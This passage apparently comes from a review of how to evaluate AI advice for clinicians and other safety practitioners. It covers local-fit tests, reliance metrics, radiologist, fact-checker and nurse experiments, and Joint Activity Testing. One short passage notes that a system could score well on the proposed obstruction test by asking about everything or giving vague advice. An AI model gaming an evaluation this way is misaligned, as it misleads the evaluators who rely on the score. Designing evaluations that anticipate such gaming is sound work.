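This evidence is thin because it comes from one conversation with a free chatbot, in the version available before early 2024, and the researchers did not compare Bard's account with observations of a real department. They also asked Bard for ways of "controlling" variability, which may have prompted answers about compliance. Two of them declare an interest in the method's success. Sujan runs a company that offers training in FRAM, and Slater works with a group that supports its users.

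In their other example, the researchers could not fill the gaps because they had limited knowledge of air traffic control. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for a model of how aircraft move around an airport. It listed 14 functions, and its suggestions for preventing runway collisions included better signs and rigorous training. The researchers recognised these as traditional remedies but were less able to tell what was missing from the 14 functions. They warn that such gaps may go undetected unless someone who knows the system checks the model.

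### Helping an analyst or working alone

Sujan and colleagues asked how a language model could help an analyst, whereas Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked how well ChatGPT and Gemini could do the analysis alone. The study used FRAM and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither chatbot used systems thinking or followed up properly on its own earlier answers.

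A poor result alone does not mean that the chatbot is a poor assistant, because an analyst working with it could correct some of these faults, such as the missing transfer. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had drawn a similar distinction in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, where they applied STPA to a car's emergency braking and to the management of electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention because it was unreliable, but that with careful design the results might surpass those of human experts. To measure how much the chatbot helps, researchers would have to compare analysts working with and without it. Sujan and colleagues made no such comparison and did not intend their study as an evaluation of performance.

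Newer work has mostly extended what the models can produce. In *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models*, Slater describes a way to turn a written account of a process into a finished FRAM diagram, using making tea and preparing a ferry for departure as examples. The instructions ask the model how the system is "supposed to work", which is work as imagined almost by definition. The resulting diagram could match the written procedure but misrepresent how crews actually prepare the ferry. *AI-assisted HAZOP* tests a related method on portable equipment for producing water and has experts review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The experts could catch a missing hazard, but to judge whether the output fits work as done, they would also need to know how crews actually run the equipment.

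The material a model is given may matter more than the model. According to the University of Minnesota Medical School's *LLM-Assisted Analysis Proves Promising for Qualitative Research*, researchers interviewed nurses and then produced several lists of the themes in the interviews, one by hand and others with language models. The nurses, who did not know which was which, largely preferred the models' lists, especially one based on notes a person had taken during the interviews. A model given an account of real work can apparently summarise it in a way the workers recognise.

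Testing the hypothesis directly would take fairly little work. Researchers who have already mapped a ward could ask a current AI system to describe the same work, and count how many of the ward's functions the description includes. Suppose staff report 33 functions, 20 in the protocol and 13 outside it. If the description includes 16 of the 20 but only 4 of the 13, it covers 80% of the written work and 31% of the unwritten work. An experienced nurse from another hospital should do the same exercise. If the nurse also names only 4 of the 13, the problem is that outsiders cannot know this ward, and a model with better training would not necessarily do better.

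Current systems are far more capable than Bard was, and one might well list the porter without prompting. But it could not account for there being only one porter on duty tonight unless somebody gave it that information.

### Who supplies the local detail

Telling a model about local conditions takes work. For *Configuration Work* (2025), Alcaras and Ricci followed eight final-year Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris from September 2024 to March 2025. The students had internships, consulting projects or research posts in fields such as law, migration and renewable energy. They met regularly to go through their use of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and the researchers analysed 30 hours of these meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of notes and about 600 conversations with the models.

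Alcaras and Ricci use "configuration work" for the labour of making a general system usable for a specific professional task. They describe four consequences:

- Workers break their activity into pieces that the system can handle, which the researchers call discretization.
- Writing prompts and checking and correcting answers clutter the day with small extra jobs.
- Workers gradually adjust their habits and expectations to what the system can do.
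- The work loses some of its texture as the system takes over repetitive tasks, and people spend more time moving its outputs around.

Local detail tends to get lost when people break up the work. A student working in criminal law found that the models had difficulty with long tasks in which each step built on earlier ones. Another said the space for entering all the context felt too small. A student who supplied several documents got less relevant replies than with one document and a precise question, so more context did not always help. Many of the students eventually stopped trying to write better prompts. Some preferred to tell the model it was an expert, which took less effort than explaining what an expert in their position would know.

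The students compared the models unfavourably with interns, who also make mistakes but learn how the office works by watching. The models needed the same instructions again and again.

Eight students at an elite university are not typical practitioners, and none of them had to make urgent decisions about safety. The systems they used are also old now, and newer ones may need less explanation. But the study identifies work that benchmarks leave out. Evaluators normally write the relevant local details into a test question. In use, a practitioner has to know which details matter, find the time to type them in and check whether the answer took account of them.

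ICT&health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth study of nearly 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their doctors. In many cases, correcting an AI draft took the doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch would have.

### Where care follows explicit protocols

If the gap between imagined and actual work causes trouble for AI advice, the advice should help most where the gap is small. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, which covers 11 studies comparing AI decision support with usual care or a non-AI system. They rated each setting as simple, complicated or complex, based on how varied the condition was, whether the decision followed set rules, how many parts the system had and how much depended on the patient's preferences. Benefits were most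 consistent where care followed an explicit protocol, as in screening, referral and alert filtering.

Two of the trials illustrate the contrast. In one, software examined routine recordings of the heart's electrical activity and alerted the clinician if the heart might be pumping weakly. The recommended next step was always an ultrasound scan of the heart, and clinicians in the group with alerts diagnosed more cases. In the other, physiotherapists treating muscle and joint pain consulted a system that found similar past patients and suggested treatments. They used a wider range of treatments than the comparison group, but after 12 weeks their patients did no better on ten measures, including pain and sleep, and worse on two, everyday functioning and ability to work.

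The pattern fits the idea that advice works best when practitioners can follow it as written. But it may instead arise because a new diagnosis is easier to bring about and count than an improvement in long-term pain. We can infer little from it about written sources, because most of these systems made predictions from patients' data and none was a general chatbot. The evidence is also weak, since Naye and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all four experimental studies and as serious or critical in the other seven.

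More important for local fit, none of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the advice or overrode it. A physiotherapist may have ignored a suggestion because the patient could not travel to the clinic twice a week, or because the system was slow. These reasons would call for different improvements, but the trial results do not show which one applied.

### A test of local fit

An evaluator can test whether advice fits local conditions without waiting for a trial. The test proposed here has four parts, and the studies above suggest how to carry out each one.

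It makes sense to observe the work as well as ask about it. For their delirium study, Luijcks and colleagues watched twelve shifts in pairs and interviewed staff. Each of those ten activities came up in only one person's interview, so one informant is not enough. When the researchers dropped these activities, practice looked closer to the protocol than it was. Dropping such activities mattered less in a second study, of blood-thinning medication around surgery, where only 3 of 33 activities in one hospital and 3 of 32 in another came from a single person. It makes sense to keep them on the list and ask other staff about them.

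The evaluator lists the adaptations and records what people do in each one, why they do it, and what they gain and give up. For example, a radiologist leaves new requests until the report is finished because the two jobs conflict. This avoids interrupting the report, but someone who may be seriously ill has to wait.

**Evaluators should build cases around a local constraint.** Each case needs three versions. In the first, the question states the constraint. In the second, the constraint exists but the question doesn't mention it, and the evaluator has a reply ready in case the AI asks. The third has no constraint, and comparing it with the others shows whether the advice changes when it should.

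Suppose a nurse asks an AI how to get a drowsy patient with a head injury to the scanner quickly. Hospital policy requires a trained escort, and the nurse is one of only two on duty in a full department. For scoring, the AI's final advice, after any reply from the evaluator, falls into one of three groups.

| Score | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Asks about the constraint and uses the reply | Asks who can escort the patient, then suggests calling the anaesthetic team |
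| Leaves room | Gives advice that works despite the constraint | Recommends any trained escort, and says what to monitor while waiting for one |
| Obstructs | Recommends something that the constraint makes impossible or unsafe | Tells the nurse to leave with the patient at once |

An AI that asks a good question and then ignores the reply belongs in the last group. The test is therefore stricter than a rubric that gives points just for asking, as HealthBench's context-seeking theme can.

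The main result is the obstruction rate, the share of cases in which the advice obstructs. If a system asks in 10 of 40 cases, leaves room in 20 and obstructs in 10, its rate is 25%. The evaluator should report the rate separately for stated and unstated constraints, because a system that obstructs only when the constraint is unstated needs to ask more questions, while obstructing even when it is stated is a more basic fault.

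A system could score well without being useful by asking about everything, so the evaluator should answer only its first two questions, as a busy nurse would. It could also score well by giving advice so vague that it allows any action, such as "arrange suitable transport", so each answer should also have to pass an ordinary rubric for errors and omissions. People who do the work should decide what counts as obstruction, and they should come from several roles because a porter and a radiologist will notice different problems.

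The score measures only how well the advice fits the wards that the evaluator studied, so another hospital would need some new cases. It also does not show what practitioners do with the advice. *Using FRAM to Model and Improve AI-Human Interactions in Legal Contract Checking* (Slater and Kunzler, 2025) suggests a way to look for problems later in the work. It represents the AI and the people who review contracts as linked functions, each of which can vary. A hospital could add AI advice to its diagram in the same way and ask, for example, what happens if the advice arrives after the porter has left.

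### When the local practice is dangerous

Some adaptations are bad, so a test that rewards advice for fitting local practice might reward an AI for helping people take dangerous shortcuts. People who skip a safety check and get away with it may skip it again, until nobody remembers that it was ever unusual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

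*Examining clinician choice to follow-up (or not) on automated notifications* (Thorpe, Strobel and Bidargaddi, 2023) shows how hard it can be to tell a sound adaptation from a shortcut. In an Australian mental health service, software flagged clients who seemed to have stopped taking their medication. Two clinicians reviewed the flags and noted why they did or did not act. They did not follow up 260 of the 331 flags.

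Many of these decisions look sensible. In 115 cases, the clinician judged that the doctor had prescribed the drug in a way that the software's rules did not cover, such as a sedative to take only when needed. These flags would probably be classed as false alarms in an error count. But in 133 cases, some of them among the 115, the notes contained little or no evidence for the decision. In 68, the only stated reason was that the client had been seeing a general practitioner. The clinicians followed up 23 of 130 flags for antidepressants, compared with 37 of 102 for antipsychotics. Thorpe and colleagues point out that guidelines may underestimate the risk of stopping antidepressants suddenly, so habitually treating these flags as minor could be a profession-wide mistake.

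A clean record is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. If an event has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So if a ward has skipped a check 300 times without harm, the risk could still be about 1 in 100, which is far too high for a fatal error.

The test should measure whether advice takes account of local conditions, without assuming that every local practice is right. Before writing the cases, the evaluator should have people from outside the ward review the list of adaptations. They can ask what danger the original rule was meant to prevent, whether the adaptation still protects against it, and whether staff go back to the rule when they have time. Skipping a check may be a reasonable trade-off if nurses do it only in an emergency, but if they also skip it on quiet afternoons, time pressure is not the reason.

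If the reviewers consider a practice unsafe, advice that goes along with it fails. To pass, the AI must identify the danger and suggest a safer course that is possible under the same constraint. Suppose a ward has stopped having a second nurse check injections at night because only one is on duty. "Always use two nurses" is correct, but the nurse can't follow it. A better answer might suggest having a pharmacist or doctor check the most dangerous drugs, and advise the nurse to report the staffing problem. Where no safe alternative exists, the AI should advise stopping and getting help, even though this holds up the work.

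Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a practice is safe, just as physicians disagree about rubrics. The evaluator should report those cases separately, because a single score would hide a dispute that the hospital needs to settle.

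## Measuring how advice changes a practitioner's decision

A test of local fit assesses the advice itself. To measure how the advice changes a decision, an evaluator also needs to know what the practitioner would have decided without it.

### Judge, see the advice, judge again

In the usual design, the practitioner judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then judges the case again. This design comes from research on how people take advice from one another.

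Without the first step, an evaluator cannot tell influence from agreement. If a doctor's final answer matches correct advice, the doctor may have changed their mind or may have had that answer all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out the cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree. From the others they calculate two ratios:

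- Relative AI reliance = initially wrong judgements that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all initially wrong judgements followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance = initially right judgements that the person keeps after wrong advice ÷ all initially right judgements followed by wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

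Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Doctor's first judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 0.45. The doctor alone gets 60 cases right, the AI alone gets 70, and the two together get 40 + 18 + 9 = 67. Perfect reliance would give 90, because neither is right in the other 10 cases.

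The advice helps this doctor, who gains 18 right answers by switching and loses 11. But the AI alone would have done better, because the doctor rejects right advice 12 times and wrong advice only 9 times. To beat the AI without accepting more of its right advice, the doctor would have to keep at least 13 of the 20 right answers that the AI advised against.

An evaluator needs both ratios because a doctor who accepted all of the AI's advice would have a perfect relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0, and a doctor who ignored it all would have the reverse.

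Experiments on explanations show that the ratios can change separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI misjudged half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without the highlighting and 38.87% with it. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without it and 69.45% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

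Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that effect alone would also have reduced self-reliance significantly. The argument is rather weak, since self-reliance did fall a little and the rise in AI reliance was of borderline statistical significance.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

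Some explanations improve one ratio but worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that explanations have rarely brought the benefits designers expected.

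### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

The two ratios score each decision with hindsight. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of X-rays like the one on the screen, and nothing suggests that this one is an exception. Following the advice is sensible, but if the advice turns out to be wrong, having followed it lowers the doctor's relative self-reliance.

Judging reliance in hindsight can also produce contradictory diagnoses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that when a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. But researchers who examined such results found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they called relying too much.

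Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This imaginary figure knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, given that information, and always chooses the better bet. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following either the AI or the person's first judgement, whichever is better on average.
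- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person, but could choose which ones.
- The actual score is the real person's score after seeing the advice.

Two formulas then divide the shortfall:

**reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

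**discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the fracture example, the baseline is 70. If the available information always revealed who was right, the benchmark would be 90. The doctor followed the AI in 18 + 11 = 29 of the 50 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also followed the AI 29 times would do so only when the AI was right and would miss just one such case, for a score of 89. The reliance loss is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, and the discrimination loss is 22/20, or 1.10. This doctor needs help to see which recommendations are doubtful, and advice to trust the AI either more or less would achieve very little.

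Real information is rarely so good. Suppose image quality divides the disagreements into a group of 30, in which the AI is right 24 times, and a group of 20, in which the doctor is right 14 times. The best policy is to follow the AI in the first group and the doctor in the second, which gives 40 + 24 + 14 = 78 correct decisions. The doctor's 67 is 23 short of perfect reliance, but this policy would recover only 11 of those 23. The evaluator should attribute those 11 to how the doctor used the advice and the other 12 to the limits of the information.

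Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission test questions and suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found only a small reliance loss but a large discrimination loss. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. That experiment was therefore unlikely to show a person and the AI together outperforming the AI alone, whatever explanation participants saw. An evaluator could use a small pilot study to check for this problem before running the main study.

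The framework is hard to apply when every case is different, as with written reviews, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right about identical cases. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate of the benchmark, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker would do, and then checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases. They also assume that the person chooses between two recommendations, so the framework does not cover a doctor who reads the advice and thinks of a third answer.

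There is no standard measure yet. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main ways of assessing reliance and finds limited research on whether they are valid across fields.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Practitioners often have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how useful this information was and how well radiologists combined it with AI predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients.

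The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the history, provided the reference answers.

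Most of the radiologists assessed each patient only once, but 33 of them assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 followed a design close to the three-step one, assessing 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18.3% closer to them, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. Seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' diagnosis, which served as the correct answer. Some of that gain may have arisen because the specialists had read the same history when they made their diagnosis.

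The average hid effects in opposite directions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who had confidently, and often correctly, ruled out an abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses log odds, where the odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

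**log odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds before advice**

An ideal radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction may miss some of the benefit but does not end up worse off. The best-fitting model included a second error, in which the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray.

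Suppose abnormalities are present in half of all cases, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 70%. The AI's estimate is also 70%. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing, and the radiologist's estimate should stay at 70%. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, whereas ideal use of the same information would have lowered them.

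Telling practitioners how accurate an AI is might not correct this error. They would also need to know what information the AI used, so that they could judge whether its agreement is independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the errors can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist without it. The study's AI dates from 2019 and read only images. A current system that also read the patient's history would leave radiologists with less information that the AI lacks, but its evidence would overlap with theirs even more.

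### Fact-checkers who made less effort

Advice can also change how hard people look for their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, updated August 2026) studied this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, with members of the public who checked statements drawn from Wikipedia. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could look things up online, and earned 35 cents for every right answer. Participants saw the advice before they began to investigate, so this was not the three-step design.

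When the AI was certain, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement than when it gave a probability of 50%. That might be a sensible way to divide their time, but it could be harmful if the AI was confident and wrong.

In this experiment, the loss of effort did only modest damage. The researchers estimated the quality of participants' own evidence with and without the AI's probability on the screen. Showing the probability made that evidence clearly worse only for statements the AI rated very likely to be false. For those, the chance that the evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

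Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence did more harm than giving the AI's evidence the wrong weight. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if participants had judged the strength of their own evidence correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they had given the AI's evidence its proper weight.

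The radiologists had made a different mistake. They underweighted the AI but did not overrate their own evidence. The researchers hypothesize that this difference arises because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. An evaluator should therefore be wary of using experiments with paid online participants to predict what nurses or pilots will do.

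In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of statements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| The person, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The person, with the probability simplified to one of three values | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person without its probability | 74.7% |
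| The AI when confident, otherwise the person with its probability | 74.9% |

Advice was useful when a person had to make every decision. When the AI could decide the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the remaining cases made no significant difference. At least for this task, a design that gives no advice can therefore do as well as one that does.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, their accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's alone. The best division of labour between people and the AI would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The researchers calculated these figures without running a new experiment,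 assuming that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

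People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison shows whether the advice helps the practitioner, and the second shows whether the pair is the best arrangement available. A hospital that is legally required to have a doctor decide may care mainly about the first.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give three examples from one set of experiments. In one, identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

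They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Another, simpler reason may be that when the AI is more accurate, there are fewer cases in which only the person is right. The pair then has less to gain from the person's judgement and more to lose when the person wrongly overrules the AI.

Pairs underperformed when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) but not when they created something such as a text or an image (0.19, which could be due to chance). Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

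Nearly all of those experiments predate current generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find new studies of generative AI and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

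Only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to the second figure, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. This omission is serious because, if a study reports only an improvement over unaided people, readers cannot tell whether the participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Evaluators should report the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases.

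The newer analysis also links better results to dividing the work between the person and the AI, and to giving explanations. The finding on explanations differs from the one in 2024, but concerns only improvement over the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both links as ideas to test, since experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

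### Limits of the three-step design

Every measure here requires a fixed correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may not have one. The same may be true of a plan for getting a patient to the scanner with one porter on duty. Even when a correct answer exists, the answer key may contain mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. A participant who rightly accepted the AI's answer in one of those cases would seem to have relied on it too much.

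The ratios are also based on fewer cases than a study's size suggests. The fracture example has 100 cases, but its relative self-reliance of 0.45 comes from only 20, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66. A more accurate AI makes this problem worse because it gives wrong advice less often. Evaluators therefore have to include extra cases of wrong advice on purpose, as Schemmer and colleagues did. To estimate accuracy in everyday use, evaluators should then weight the results by how common wrong advice is in that setting. Even the weighted estimate will no longer apply if the AI's quality suddenly drops.

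Because both ratios leave out the cases of agreement, they can also miss harm done by the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. In the 10 X-rays that both the doctor and the AI misread, the advice might have stopped the doctor from looking again.

Finally, asking for a first judgement may change how people use the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, which they saw either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who had to decide first found the advice less useful. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who judged first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing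 when to follow it.

A two-week gap between the unaided and aided readings, as in the radiologist study, makes the first answer less likely to influence the second. But people do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the advice. Another option is to show a randomly chosen group the advice straight away and compare their final accuracy with that of the people who judged first. If practitioners will normally see the advice at the start, this group gives the better estimate of joint performance, but the other group is still needed to calculate the ratios.

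## Testing people and AI together when the advice is wrong

When an AI is usually right, an average over all cases is a poor guide to what happens when it is wrong. Two methods test those cases directly. Joint Activity Testing compares how people perform with and without an AI across cases where its predictions range from good to misleading. The Resilience Stress Test measures how much of their accuracy people keep when the advice is wrong, or when the AI deteriorates partway through a task.

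### Performance at rising levels of difficulty

David Woods, whose account of brittleness appears earlier, developed Joint Activity Testing with Dane Morey and Michael Rayo at Ohio State University, starting in 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method measures how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases, to anticipate how they will respond to untested situations.

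The evaluator orders the test cases by difficulty, measures how well people and AI perform together on each, and plots performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots joint performance graphs. They can show efficiency as well as accuracy, and a sudden drop in the curve is a sign of brittleness.

Suppose people use two tools on cases at four levels of difficulty, with these percentages of right decisions:

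| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tool A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 82.5 |
| With tool B | 95 | 94 | 93 | 48 | 82.5 |

The averages are the same, but tool B's users do much worse on the hardest cases. The example also shows the risk of using the curve to predict untested situations. If the evaluator had stopped at level 3, tool B would have looked better and steadier, and the curve would have shown no sign of the sharp drop after that level.

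### Nurses and misleading predictions

The lab's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a much larger one, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Better performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others.

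All the cases came with a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). There were four conditions:

- the display with no help from AI
- the display with an AI prediction, a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the display with AI annotations, which highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
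- the display with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. For example, if those averages are 7 and 4, the gap is 3 points. If a misleading prediction then lowers the rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 4, performance is 100% worse, because participants are no more concerned about that patient than about the average non-emergency patient. At 120% worse, the rating would be 3.4. The percentages don't mean that participants made twice as many mistakes, and they don't measure harm to patients, since the cases were in the past.

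The losses were larger than the gains, but the rating scale and the cases could explain some of the difference. In the example, a rating of 7 can rise by only 3 points but can fall much further. The algorithm also did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it, where bad advice could worsen their performance much more than good advice could improve it.

Those cases are also the most worrying. Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case, so in principle each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. But when the algorithm gave a misleading prediction for a routine case, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

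Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the data on the screen did not support the prediction. On their own, the annotations helped and harmed nurses' performance in similar ways to the predictions, but less strongly. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. None of the four conditions showed the prediction less prominently, so nurses might have paid more attention to the annotations if the prediction had been a plain number.

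Further analysis suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. In the AI Frontiers article, the researchers argue that the predictions seem to have changed how the nurses thought about the patients, and that the problem was not due to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. Ratings alone are weak evidence for this, because a nurse who reconsidered the patient's data could give the same rating as one who simply moved towards the AI's number. A record of which data the nurses looked at, and for how long, would help distinguish the two.

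Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The researchers allowed for differences in experience in their analysis, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would respond. On a ward, a nurse could also go to the bedside, ask a colleague or check again in ten minutes. The study shows that a misleading prediction can distort a nurse's assessment of a patient, but it doesn't show how often the nurse would discover the mistake in time.

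### What the researchers require of a test

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that Morey, Rayo and Woods propose for AI in safety-critical work:

1. Evaluate the people and the AI together.
2. Test them across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

The second requirement means reporting results separately for good, mediocre and poor advice, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. An evaluator who tested nurses only with accurate predictions would have found a large benefit and no danger.

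AI Frontiers adds a third rule, that fixing the failures found in a test does not make a system safe, because every test misses some weaknesses and a fix can create new ones. It calls for evaluations to focus on helping practitioners recognise unexpected failures and recover from them. The nursing study tested only part of this, since participants could not correct their ratings as the patient's condition changed.

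The team is also working on design principles. The first is that a machine should show people how its picture of the world is wrong, even when it cannot detect the error itself. A designer could partly do this by showing which data a prediction used and how old they are. A nurse who saw that the prediction left out the last hour's readings would have a reason to doubt it.

Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, as its developers admit, and it takes considerable expertise. They are writing software to prepare cases faster and a guide to simpler analyses. They also report that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities, even though the technologies had all looked impressive on their own. The method is evidently good at finding weaknesses, but a hospital choosing between two tools also needs a common measure to tell which tool's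 weaknesses are worse.

### Accuracy before and after wrong advice

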